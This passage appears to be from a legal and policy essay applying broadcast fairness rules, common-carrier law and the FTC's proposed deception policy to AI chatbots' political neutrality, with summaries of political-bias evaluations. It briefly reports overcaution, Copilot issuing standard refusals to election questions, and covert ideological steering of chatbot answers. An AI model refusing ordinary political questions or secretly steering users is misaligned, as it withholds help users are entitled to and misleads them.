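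*Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), by Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa, compared radio formats before and after the repeal. The share of AM stations with news, talk or other informational formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995, while the share of FM stations rose from about 5% to about 7%. If the doctrine had protected serious discussion, there should have been less of it after the repeal. But the repeal may not have caused the increase. AM stations were losing music listeners to FM and needed something else to broadcast, and satellite distribution had made national talk shows cheap, including Rush Limbaugh's, which went national in 1988. A count of formats also does not show whether the new programmes presented more than one side. The Center for American Progress and Free Press, two organisations that favour more regulation, examined 257 news and talk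 stations in 2007 and classified 91% of their weekday talk programming as conservative. They attributed this mainly to station ownership, not to the repeal.

Defenders of the doctrine can point to the anti-smoking messages it put on the air. In 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking, and cigarette consumption per person fell while the messages ran. Some conservatives, including the activist Phyllis Schlafly, wanted to keep the doctrine because they saw it as protection against liberal networks. But in 1987 President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into law, calling it "antagonistic to the freedom of expression guaranteed by the First Amendment" (quoted in the Media Law Resource Center's *Jimmy Kimmel Two the President and the FCC Go Rogue*).

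The evidence that the fairness doctrine chilled coverage of controversial issues is suggestive, and this matters for AI because a developer can avoid a subject more easily than a station could. A station that dropped politics had to broadcast something else in its place, whereas a chatbot can return a standard refusal, as Microsoft's Copilot did for election questions in 2024. A fairness rule for chatbots would therefore need to include a duty to address controversial issues, the half of the doctrine that the FCC hardly ever enforced.

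### Equal time and the dispute over *The View*

An equal-time case begins when a candidate appears in a non-exempt programme on a station. The station must record the free time in its public political file as soon as possible. A rival then has one week to ask for an equal opportunity and must prove that both are legally qualified candidates for the same office. According to the FCC's notice of January 21, 2026, the station must give the rival comparable time and placement, not identical airtime, so it can't offer a dawn slot in return for a prime-time appearance. If the station refuses, the rival can complain to the FCC.

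Congress added the exemptions to the equal time rule in 1959, after the FCC decided that Chicago stations owed time to Lar Daly, a perennial candidate, because they had shown the mayor in their newscasts. The exemptions cover genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, and live coverage of news events. Broadcasters have often relied on them. In 1980 Senator Edward Kennedy, who was challenging President Carter for the Democratic nomination, wanted airtime before the Illinois primary to answer Carter on the economy. The networks argued that Carter's press conference had been a news event, and Kennedy lost in *Kennedy for President Committee v. FCC* (1980).

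Entertainment programmes had no such protection. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*, many stations refused to show Ronald Reagan's old films while he was running for office, and Californian stations dropped Arnold Schwarzenegger's in 2003. The case for the rule, according to the chapter, is that it gives airtime to lesser-known candidates with views outside the two main parties.

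The FCC gradually came to treat talk shows as news interviews, which are exempt from the equal time rule. *Brendan Carr's 'Equal Time' Threat Against The View Is Blatantly Unconstitutional* (Reason, 2026) lists the programmes it treated this way, starting with Phil Donahue's in 1984 and including *The Jerry Springer Show*, *The Howard Stern Show* and, in 2002, ABC's *The View*. The FCC considers whether the programme is regularly scheduled, whether the broadcaster or an independent producer controls it, and whether its producers choose guests for newsworthiness rather than to help or harm a candidate.

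In the January notice, the FCC's Media Bureau wrote that each exemption covered only the programme that had asked for it. It said it had seen no evidence that any current daytime or late-night talk show qualified, and that programmes with partisan motives would not qualify. The Bureau had some precedent for a strict reading, since the FCC had refused to exempt Jack Paar's *Tonight Show* in 1960. CBS News' *FCC says TV talk shows must offer equal time to political candidates* reported that Anna Gomez, the Democratic commissioner, called the notice misleading because the FCC had not changed any rule.

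The first dispute involved James Talarico, a Texas state legislator then running in the Democratic Senate primary. In February Stephen Colbert said that CBS had told him not to broadcast an interview with Talarico on his late-night show. CBS denied it. Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where the rule does not apply, and it drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*.

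Talarico had also appeared on *The View*. On February 11 the Media Bureau wrote to KTRK-TV, ABC's Houston station, to ask whether it had filed a record of the appearance and whether the programme was a news interview. In March it told the station to petition for a ruling, according to *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABCs The View Qualifies*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website. ABC filed the petition on May 7, relying on the 2002 ruling and arguing that section 315 itself might no longer be constitutional. On May 22, 2026, the FCC requested comment on both points and stressed that the rule does not forbid any interview.

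ABC's supporters replied that the rule makes many interviews impractical. Reason pointed out that a station that interviewed one candidate for governor of California could owe time to the 60 others on the ballot. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press made a similar argument in its comments, summarised in its article *Interviews on ‘The View’ should be exempt from FCC’s equal time rule*. The Future of Free Speech (2026), a research centre that filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union and others, added that the 2002 ruling had stood for 24 years and that due process bars an agency from punishing a broadcaster for relying in good faith on the agency's own guidance.

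Some chilling effect was visible within months. Tani (2026), in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, reported that the programme had booked fewer candidates since February. That fits the broadcasters' account better than most of the evidence from 1985 does, because the change followed a specific inquiry, though an election-year guest list can shrink for other reasons.

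ABC also complained that the FCC had gone after television programmes it saw as hostile to the Trump administration and left talk radio alone, where candidates often appear without their opponents (Anews, *ABC*, 2026). The statute covers both media, but the January notice addressed only television. Terry and Ugland (2026), in *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule*, describe the notice as a departure from the FCC's long-standing broad reading of the exemption. They also note that in 2024 Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, accused NBC of evading the rule after Kamala Harris appeared on *Saturday Night Live*, although NBC had offered Donald Trump equal time.

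A court has since ruled against the FCC in a related case. In April 2026, a day after Trump demanded that ABC fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, the FCC ordered an early review of the licences of ABC's eight stations, saying it was investigating employment discrimination. On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan issued a preliminary injunction against the review, finding that ABC was likely to prove retaliation. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation* reports that she pointed to at least 11 times Trump had publicly urged the FCC to strip ABC of its licences, but declined to issue a broader order against informal pressure. TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review* reports that Carr said the FCC would appeal. The injunction does not decide whether *The View* is a news programme.

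The wording of the exemption made this dispute possible. Officials cannot measure newsworthiness the way they measure airtime, so they have to judge why a producer chose a guest, and politicians appoint those officials. A balance rule for AI that depended on a developer's motives would give them the same power over training. The Federal Trade Commission's July 2026 proposal to treat undisclosed ideological steering as deception raises the same problem.

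### Balance without a schedule

To the extent that the fairness doctrine worked, it did so because a station's editors chose the topics, guests and hours, so a lopsided schedule was evidence of their choices. A chatbot's users choose the topics. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who ask about a proposed income tax rise want help writing a letter against it. The chatbot's total output will lean heavily against the tax even if the model would write equally good letters for the other side, so counting the words for each side would measure the users' opinions.

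A regulator could instead demand balance within each answer. This rule is easy to state, and it works for an open question such as whether a tax rise is a good idea. It works much less well when a user asks for a speech in favour of the rise, because the user already knows there is another side and wants help arguing this one. The rule also requires someone to decide which questions are controversial. The FCC decided case by case, after a complaint, but a developer has to decide in advance for every subject its users may raise, including some where one side is wrong about the facts.

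Balance over a whole conversation, or over everything one person has asked, would come closer to a viewer's experience of a station. But no outsider can check it without reading private conversations.

A tester can check a chatbot's political balance by comparing its responses to similar requests. For example, the tester can repeatedly ask for speeches supporting and opposing a tax, then compare their length, quality, caveats and refusals. This tests how the model would treat people on either side, regardless of what users actually ask. The fairness doctrine and the equal time rule, by contrast, dealt only with what a station had actually aired.

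Chatbots also differ from broadcasters in who makes the opposing case. Under section 315 the rival candidate appears in person, and the station may not censor what the rival says. In *Red Lion* the Supreme Court used John Stuart Mill's argument that people need to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. A chatbot that presents both sides of a tax debate writes both itself, so if it gives opponents of the tax a weak argument, no opponent is there to correct it.

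### A ballot with 61 names

California's June 2026 primary ballot listed 61 candidates for governor. A 54-year-old Democrat uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates fitted his values. Claude helped him narrow the race to two Democrats and discussed strategy with him, and he finished the ballot in half an hour. *The New Republic* retells his story from a *New York Times* report, which also describes a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for.

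Equal treatment in the style of section 315 would give each candidate the same space. At 100 words each, the reply would be 6,100 words long and take about 25 minutes to read. The voter would spend nearly his whole half hour on the governor's race and still not have an answer, because he asked for a selection, and any useful selection treats the candidates unequally.

Equal treatment could still apply to the process. The chatbot should consider all 61 candidates, judge them by the standards the voter gave, and tell him how it cut the list. A Republican who described opposite values should get an equally good match. The strategic advice should also be sound. California sends the two leading candidates to the general election regardless of party, so a voter has reason to ask whether his favourite can finish in the top two. But a chatbot that answers mainly from polls will steer people away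 from minor candidates. Less is also written about those candidates online, so the model may have little information about their positions. Equal time gave such candidates a chance to reach voters, and a chatbot could reduce that chance without preferring any party.

Older tools for matching voters with parties avoid some of these problems by using a fixed method. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by a federal agency, asks every user the same questions and compares their answers with those the parties submitted. In 2019 a court in Cologne temporarily blocked it because users could compare themselves with only eight parties at a time, which the court thought disadvantaged small parties. The court could identify that fault because the tool's design was public and the same for everyone.

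Chatbots have done worse in a comparable test. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority gave four chatbots profiles of voters whose views matched particular parties. In more than half the cases, the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first, the right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever the profile. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the profile fitted them exactly. An American test of whether chatbots lean left or right might have missed this, since the chatbots favoured one party on each side. Persuasion experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots can change political opinions, so such errors could affect votes.

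### How researchers measure slant

Early studies gave chatbots questionnaires designed to place people on a political map, and many models scored left of centre. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, showed that these results are fragile. The questionnaires force a choice between fixed options, and models' answers changed when they could respond freely or when the wording differed slightly. People also seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire. Röttger and colleagues later built *IssueBench* (2025), a set of 2.49 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues. The models they tested leaned in similar directions on many issues. On a subset of issues, the models matched the opinions of Democratic voters more often than those of Republican voters.

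Developers now publish tests of their own. In *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI described about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and charged. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than another;
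- belittling the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- refusing without good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and that strongly charged liberal questions biased answers more than charged conservative ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use showed signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics. The share of political answers that showed bias would be higher and more useful.

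For *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave chatbots pairs of prompts that asked for the same task from opposite political positions, such as essays defending the Democratic and Republican approaches to health care. The test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and a Claude model graded whether both requests in a pair got equally thorough and willing help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Differences of a point or two at the top mean little, especially with a Claude model as the grader, but the gap to Llama 4 is large.

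The paired prompts measure consistency, and a model can be consistent by writing two equally one-sided essays. Anthropic therefore separately scored how often the answers acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with a different grader.

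For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including Democrats, perceived nearly every model as leaning left. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. According to The New Republic, a *Washington Post* test in June 2026 also found that most chatbots tilted left. The exception was Google's Gemini, which presented both sides far more often than any other chatbot.

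Developers' tests and outsiders' tests can disagree without either being wrong. A chatbot may help Democrats and Republicans equally well with essays and still answer a direct question about gun control in a way that most Americans place on the left. Human ratings also use the public's idea of the middle as the standard, and that idea varies by country and changes over time. Raters can count an accurate answer as biased, too. The New Republic notes that some of what people score as "woke" is a chatbot declining to confirm a conspiracy theory. Developers have replaced most of the models in the 2025 studies, so the rankings are out of date, but the differences between the methods remain.

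### Can a model be neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral. Developers' choices of training text, raters and rules favour some opinions. An answer's wording also favours a side, as in the choice between "estate tax" and "death tax" for the same tax, and so does the range of options it considers. An answer about income tax that weighs a small rise against no rise leaves out people who want to abolish the tax and people who want to double it. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, since silence tends to favour existing policy.

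The same authors think neutrality is still worth approximating. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating it as a matter of degree. They describe eight techniques, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, saying openly that an answer takes a side, and encouraging a variety of models with different outlooks. Each has a drawback. Refusing withholds information, several views take longer to read, and a variety of models helps only people who use more than one.

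Their reply is convincing for faults that show up in a comparison. If a model writes a fundraising letter for one party and refuses to write one for the other, a tester can demonstrate the difference and the developer can correct it without a theory of the political centre. The reply helps less in deciding which positions belong in the answer about income tax. A developer could include every position held by a party in the legislature, or every position above a set share of public support. People could inspect either rule, but both would exclude some of the candidates on a ballot with 61 names.

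## Neutral carriage: common carriers and viewpoint-neutrality rules

A telephone company must connect a caller who wants income tax doubled on the same terms as one who wants it abolished, and nobody expects it to supply the other side of either argument. Common carriage keeps the carrier out of the debate, unlike the fairness doctrine, which made broadcasters add to it. Texas and Florida have tried to impose a duty like the carrier's on social media platforms. Federal officials are now making a different demand, that AI models themselves be neutral.

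### What makes a business a carrier

English judges required innkeepers and ferrymen to serve any traveller who could pay, and American law later put railways, telegraph companies and telephone companies under similar duties. In communications, a common carrier offers to serve everyone on the same terms and does not pick its customers one by one. Its customers write the messages, which the Supreme Court described in *FCC v. Midwest Video Corp.* (1979) as "intelligence of their own design and choosing". The carrier delivers what it receives, and the Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information the user has chosen "without change in the form or content".

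These features make the duty tolerable. A company that passes on a call unchanged has no message of its own that the rule could disturb, and nobody mistakes the caller's opinions for the company's. Broadcasters are not common carriers under the same Act. In *Midwest Video* the Court struck down FCC rules requiring cable operators to open channels to the public, because the rules turned them into common carriers.

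Even telephone companies do not carry everything. They block illegal robocalls, and in 2018 the FCC classified text messaging as an information service, outside the common carrier rules, partly so that wireless companies could keep blocking spam. Social media platforms also need to block unwanted messages, on a much larger scale.

### The Texas and Florida laws

Both states acted in 2021, after the large platforms suspended Donald Trump. Florida's SB 7072 barred big platforms from banning candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day when the candidate was running statewide. It also barred them from suppressing the work of sizeable news organisations because of its content. Texas's HB 20 was simpler and broader, forbidding platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to "censor" users or posts because of their viewpoint. Censorship included removing a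 post, demoting it or cutting off its advertising income. The law made exceptions for unlawful material and for some threats and incitement.

Legislators in both states compared platforms to common carriers, and Justice Clarence Thomas had suggested earlier that year that the comparison might hold for some of them. Platforms invite everybody to join. Their users write the posts, and few readers attribute a stranger's post to Facebook. A user who leaves a dominant platform loses the audience there, much as a telephone customer who switched companies would lose contacts if rival networks did not connect. Section 230 also protects platforms on the basis that they are not the publishers of what users post, so the laws' defenders found it odd that the same companies claimed a publisher's rights.

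Platforms are least like common carriers in how they deliver posts, because they rank, recommend and label them, and users accept community standards when they sign up. For reasons like these, the federal appeals court for Florida held in 2022 that platforms were not carriers and blocked most of the state's SB 7072. The appeals court for Texas upheld that state's HB 20 a few months later. The law professor Eugene Volokh had argued in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* (2021) that a state might be able to make platforms host lawful posts regardless of viewpoint, but could not tell them which posts to recommend.

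### *Moody v. NetChoice*

The Supreme Court took both cases and in July 2024 set aside both appeals court decisions. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had challenged the laws on their face, so it had to show that their unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at feeds such as Facebook's. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered direct messages, payment apps or online marketplaces, or what the First Amendment required there.

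Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices on this point, nevertheless explained why the Texas court was wrong about feeds. A platform that decides which posts to include, and in what order, produces its own compilation, as a newspaper does. Texas wanted to change the mix of opinions in that compilation, and the Court held that a state may not do so to "un-bias" private speech. Kagan also listed the kinds of post that HB 20 would stop platforms from removing, including posts that support Nazi ideology or encourage teenage suicide. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, dismissed this part of the opinion as non-binding and complained that the majority had ignored the common carrier argument.

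The Court did suggest that delivering direct messages might involve less editorial choice than curating a feed, so a viewpoint-neutrality rule could be upheld for messages, though not for feeds.

In a footnote, the Court also left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, giving them what they seem to want without any content standards. The ACLU (2026), in comments to a federal agency, contrasted such feeds with the "user-agnostic" judgments in platforms' written standards, and classed AI models with the protected judgments. It cited OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells ChatGPT to avoid erotica and gore and to answer factual questions from reliable sources. This argument fits a developer that has written such a policy and trains its model to follow it, but a chatbot trained only to maximise users' approval would look more like the feeds in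 the footnote. In her concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a platform asks a language model to remove hateful posts and the model determines what is hateful.

The appeals courts then sent both cases back to trial judges. In November 2024 the appeals court for Texas told the trial judge to establish which services HB 20 covers and how each moderates. Neither case had reached a final judgment by mid-2025, so the five justices' discussion of feeds remains the best guide to how the Court would treat a viewpoint rule.

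Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control, and that the First Amendment risks becoming a general veto on regulation. Mei thinks current doctrine also protects most AI-generated content. Reviving the older idea would help the case for carriage rules on platforms, where users write posts that could circulate. It would help less with chatbots, which don't carry other people's posts.

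### A question with nobody on the other end

If a voter asks "Should income tax go up?", a telephone company would deliver the question to another person, while a chatbot would write its own reply. HB 20's rule has nothing to apply to in the chatbot's case, because no outside author has written a post that the company could leave up, demote or remove.

A carrier is neutral when it delivers a message unchanged. A developer also cannot be neutral in this way, because there is no earlier version of the tax answer to leave unchanged. Any answer must include some arguments and omit others. Going back to the model from before post-training would not help, because a model at that stage continues text and often does not answer questions.

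It is hard to describe a model as carrying the messages of the millions of people who wrote its training text, because they did not send anything to the voter and the model blends their work into sentences that none of them wrote. The analogy with a common carrier is stronger when a chatbot searches the web and links to articles, because those have authors who may want equal treatment. Even then, in the nearest precedent, *Zhang v. Baidu.com* (2014), a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy writers whose work a Chinese search engine had left out of its results, holding that the First Amendment protected the engine's selection.

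### Access, hosting and equal help

Like common carriers, the main chatbots do offer their service to the public, and they are open to almost anyone who agrees to their terms and lives in a country they serve. A legislature could forbid developers to refuse or close an account because of the customer's lawful political opinions, and this rule would not change the chatbots' answers. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools gave military recruiters worse access than other employers, reasoning that the recruiters' presence did not alter the schools' own speech. Most American anti-discrimination laws do not cover political opinion, though the District of Columbia's covers political affiliation. It is harder to show that the rule is needed than that it would be legal, because the account bans that developers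 publicise mostly concern fraud, hacking and covert influence campaigns.

Access matters more to businesses that build products on another company's model. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A telephone company could not have done this, because carriers must often serve their competitors. A similar duty on AI developers would protect smaller firms from sudden cut-offs, but it would also make developers share limited computing capacity with their rivals. The duty would be a matter for competition law and would have little to do with a model's values, unless a developer started cutting off customers for the opinions their products express.

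Companies that host other people's models, such as Hugging Face and cloud marketplaces, come closest to common carriers because they deliver the weights unaltered. If one of them refused a lawful model because of its politics, the refusal would look like the conduct the Texas legislature was targeting, and Volokh's distinction between hosting and recommending would apply with little change. A host would still want to refuse some models, as Hugging Face did when it blocked one trained on 4chan posts.

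Some users already know what they want to say, such as a man who asks for help with a petition against the tax. The chatbot's role is then closer to a typewriter's, and closer still if he only wants his text translated or its spelling corrected. Viewpoint neutrality has a definite meaning in this case. The chatbot should help him as readily and as well as it helps a neighbour petitioning for the tax, and researchers can test this with paired prompts like Anthropic's.

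Turning that standard into law would be harder. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs. A developer would argue that it is in the same position as the designer, while the state would argue that the developer sells a writing tool. The outcome would depend on whether a model's outputs are the developer's speech. Legislators would also face the problem of Kagan's list again. A duty to help regardless of viewpoint would cover an essay praising suicide unless the law made an exception, and each exception would require officials to draw a line between opinions. Equal help with lawful political writing is easier to secure through developers' own commitments or contract terms.

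### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

The federal government has used its contracts to promote neutrality in AI models. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order was partly a reaction to Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 had generated images that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

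The Office of Management and Budget issued the implementing memo in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, model documentation, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, such as evaluation results, but should avoid demanding the model's weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor would not comply, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

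A government that buys a tool can usually decide what the tool should do. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed joint comments against extending neutrality rules to the private market, but they concede that the order may well be lawful for models the government itself buys. The government's power ends where it uses a purchase to control everything else the seller does. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme.

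AI makes that limit hard to respect. A developer can give an agency its own system prompt and leave the public product alone. But if it retrains the weights to satisfy the government and sells the same weights to everyone, ordinary users get the government's preferred values too. The order also takes sides while asking for neutrality. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the ideas it objects to, and names no counterparts on the right. To a vendor deciding how its model should discuss a tax that falls unequally on different racial groups, the order would suggest that the government is mainly looking for left-leaning bias.

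State officials have targeted models sold to the public. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer law, although such a ranking is an opinion and Microsoft's chatbot had apparently declined to give one. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the sole intent of impairing constitutional rights. The clause probably reaches few chatbots, because private companies do not ordinarily violate the First Amendment by refusing to say something.

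### The FTC's deception argument

A theory much like Bailey's became a federal proposal a year later. To prove deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the Federal Trade Commission must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a 2–0 vote to seek comments on a policy statement that would apply this test to AI companies that steer their models. Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025 as part of an effort to override state AI laws.

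Comments on the FTC's proposed policy statement closed on July 31. PYMNTS, a trade news site, later reported that the agency had not said when it might issue a final version, and none had come to light by late November. A final version would not have the force of a rule. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), but companies read it as a forecast of whom the agency will investigate.

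The argument, which the law firm Steptoe summarises in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, has six steps:

1. AI companies tell consumers, outright or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers rely on the answers, and they reasonably expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other goal gives consumers something worse than they expect.
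4. This is material, because consumers may pay for a product that does not work as advertised or may act on worse advice.
5. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was obeying a state law.
6. A state law that requires such steering therefore conflicts with Section 5, and federal law prevails.

The FTC does not count hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limitations, as steering. It also excludes limits that a developer sets for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect. A company can avoid liability for its other objectives by disclosing them prominently enough to change what users expect.

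### What companies promise and consumers expect

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, accepts more of this than the other critics do. He agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5, that a company's motive is irrelevant, that fine print cannot correct a misleading impression, and that deliberate steering differs from a technical error. He objects to how the FTC gets from those principles to a presumption about a whole industry.

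Sayyed argues that the FTC's own 1983 policy on deception requires the agency to find an implied promise in a particular company's words and, unless the promise is obvious from those words, to have evidence such as surveys that consumers understood it that way. Here the FTC combined slogans from different companies, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", and read a single promise into them. Sayyed regards these phrases as puffery, the vague boasting that consumers discount. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories add that the promises differ. xAI advertised a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", whereas Anthropic said that it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure", so a user who chose Claude for that description had little reason to expect accuracy to be its only aim.

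The FTC's main evidence about consumers is a report that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed points out that this may show reliance, but not what people think developers train for. Users who never check an answer may still expect the model to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC accepts that systems legitimately pursue several goals at once and that users may want inaccurate output, for example in creative work. The FTC therefore needs a way to tell which undisclosed goals break users' expectations, and it admits in a footnote that this may be hard. The ACLU thinks that consumers' expectations could support the opposite conclusion, since people may well assume that an AI tool obeys anti-discrimination law.

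### Worse than what?

The claim that steering makes outputs worse assumes a better output to compare them with. Some questions have one. If a model trained to flatter a company gives the wrong date for its bankruptcy, anyone can check. The tax question has no agreed best answer, and neither does most advice. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), for example, the law firm ZwillGen reports that its lawyers asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and no fact could settle the difference.

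The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories take this objection further. They argue that developers do not start from a truthful model and then bend it, because the post-training that makes a model useful already consists of judgments about which answers are better. They are right that no such unsteered model exists, but this does not show that all steering is honest. Every newspaper selects its stories, yet one that took secret payments to support a tax rise would still have misled its readers. Sayyed's revision keeps this distinction and would limit the theory to things that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it claimed to use.

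The FTC also has little evidence that the conduct it describes happens. BCLP notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and Sayyed traces the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts to one news story about an employee's remarks. A better documented case of steering came in July 2025, when Grok's answer changed overnight, reportedly after new instructions from xAI. But the FTC's examples are all of steering towards "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices". Sayyed considers this selectivity unprincipled. He argues that an undisclosed safety refusal frustrates a user's request just as an undisclosed view about equity does, so the FTC should require disclosure in both cases or show that consumers expect one and not the other.

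Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, the media advocacy group, defend the practices that the FTC singles out. They argue that training data reflect past discrimination, so correcting for it removes inaccuracies. ZwillGen illustrates this with facial recognition. Early systems trained mostly on white men's faces failed more often on everyone else, and developers fixed this by changing the data and the training. The example is persuasive for tasks with right answers, but less so for a chatbot's account of a contested historical question, where critics and defenders of a correction may disagree about what accuracy requires.

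Sayyed wants proof of materiality too. He thinks consumers plausibly care whether a system serves a hidden agenda. But the 1983 policy calls for caution over implied claims, and the steering may affect only a few answers on contested topics. Under the policy, the FTC should also look closely before acting against cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate. Many chatbots fit that description, although users cannot easily evaluate every answer.

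### State law and free speech

The claim that Section 5 overrides state law is the weakest part of the FTC's argument. The FTC's main target is Colorado's AI law, revised in 2026, which covers automated decisions about people. The FTC fears that such laws push companies to distort outputs to avoid unequal results between groups. But its own theory treats a company that discloses its objectives as honest, so a company can obey Colorado's law and tell its customers that it does. Sayyed concludes that there is no conflict, and Steptoe describes the same way to comply with both. The ACLU adds that a system that screens tenants or job applicants is making decisions, which anti-discrimination law has long regulated as conduct. On that view, a rule against biased screening does not compel false speech, just as a rule against biased landlords does not.

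The critics' main constitutional objection is that the FTC would be judging opinions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories ask readers to imagine an agency declaring that newspapers have promised the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They think nobody would call this consumer protection, and they warn that a later FTC could use the power against a model's statements about vaccines or climate science. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a similar case from February 2026, when the FTC warned Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users. The newspaper comparison is strong for the tax question but weaker for a narrow promise. If a company advertised a chatbot as nonpartisan and secretly instructed it to favour one party, the FTC could act against the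 advertisement, as it has against a company that claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer.

The two sides disagree less about disclosure than about the rest. Courts let the government require businesses to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A company that had to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be publishing the government's opinion of its product, and Sayyed suggests a safe harbour limited to factual statements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories think a duty to publish system prompts might survive in court, since the text already exists and a developer need not characterise its own beliefs. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. The "woke AI" order already lets vendors comply partly by disclosing system prompts. Anyone reading a published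 prompt could see an instruction to favour one side of the tax debate, but not a lean that came from post-training. Outsiders would have to find that by testing the model's answers.

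## Authorship: whether a developer speaks through its model

American courts ask who is speaking in two kinds of cases. If a legislature orders a developer to change its model's answers, the First Amendment applies only if the answers are someone's protected speech or someone has a right to receive them. A person who sues over a harmful answer has to show that the developer is legally responsible for it. Developers would like courts to treat them as speakers when they challenge a law, but not when they are sued over an answer.

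### Writing, editing, hosting and making a tool

Suppose a columnist writes that income tax should rise. She chooses every word, and her newspaper's editor reads the column before deciding to print it. A social platform that hosts a user's post making the same argument has usually neither written nor read it. The maker of the columnist's typewriter knows nothing about the argument.

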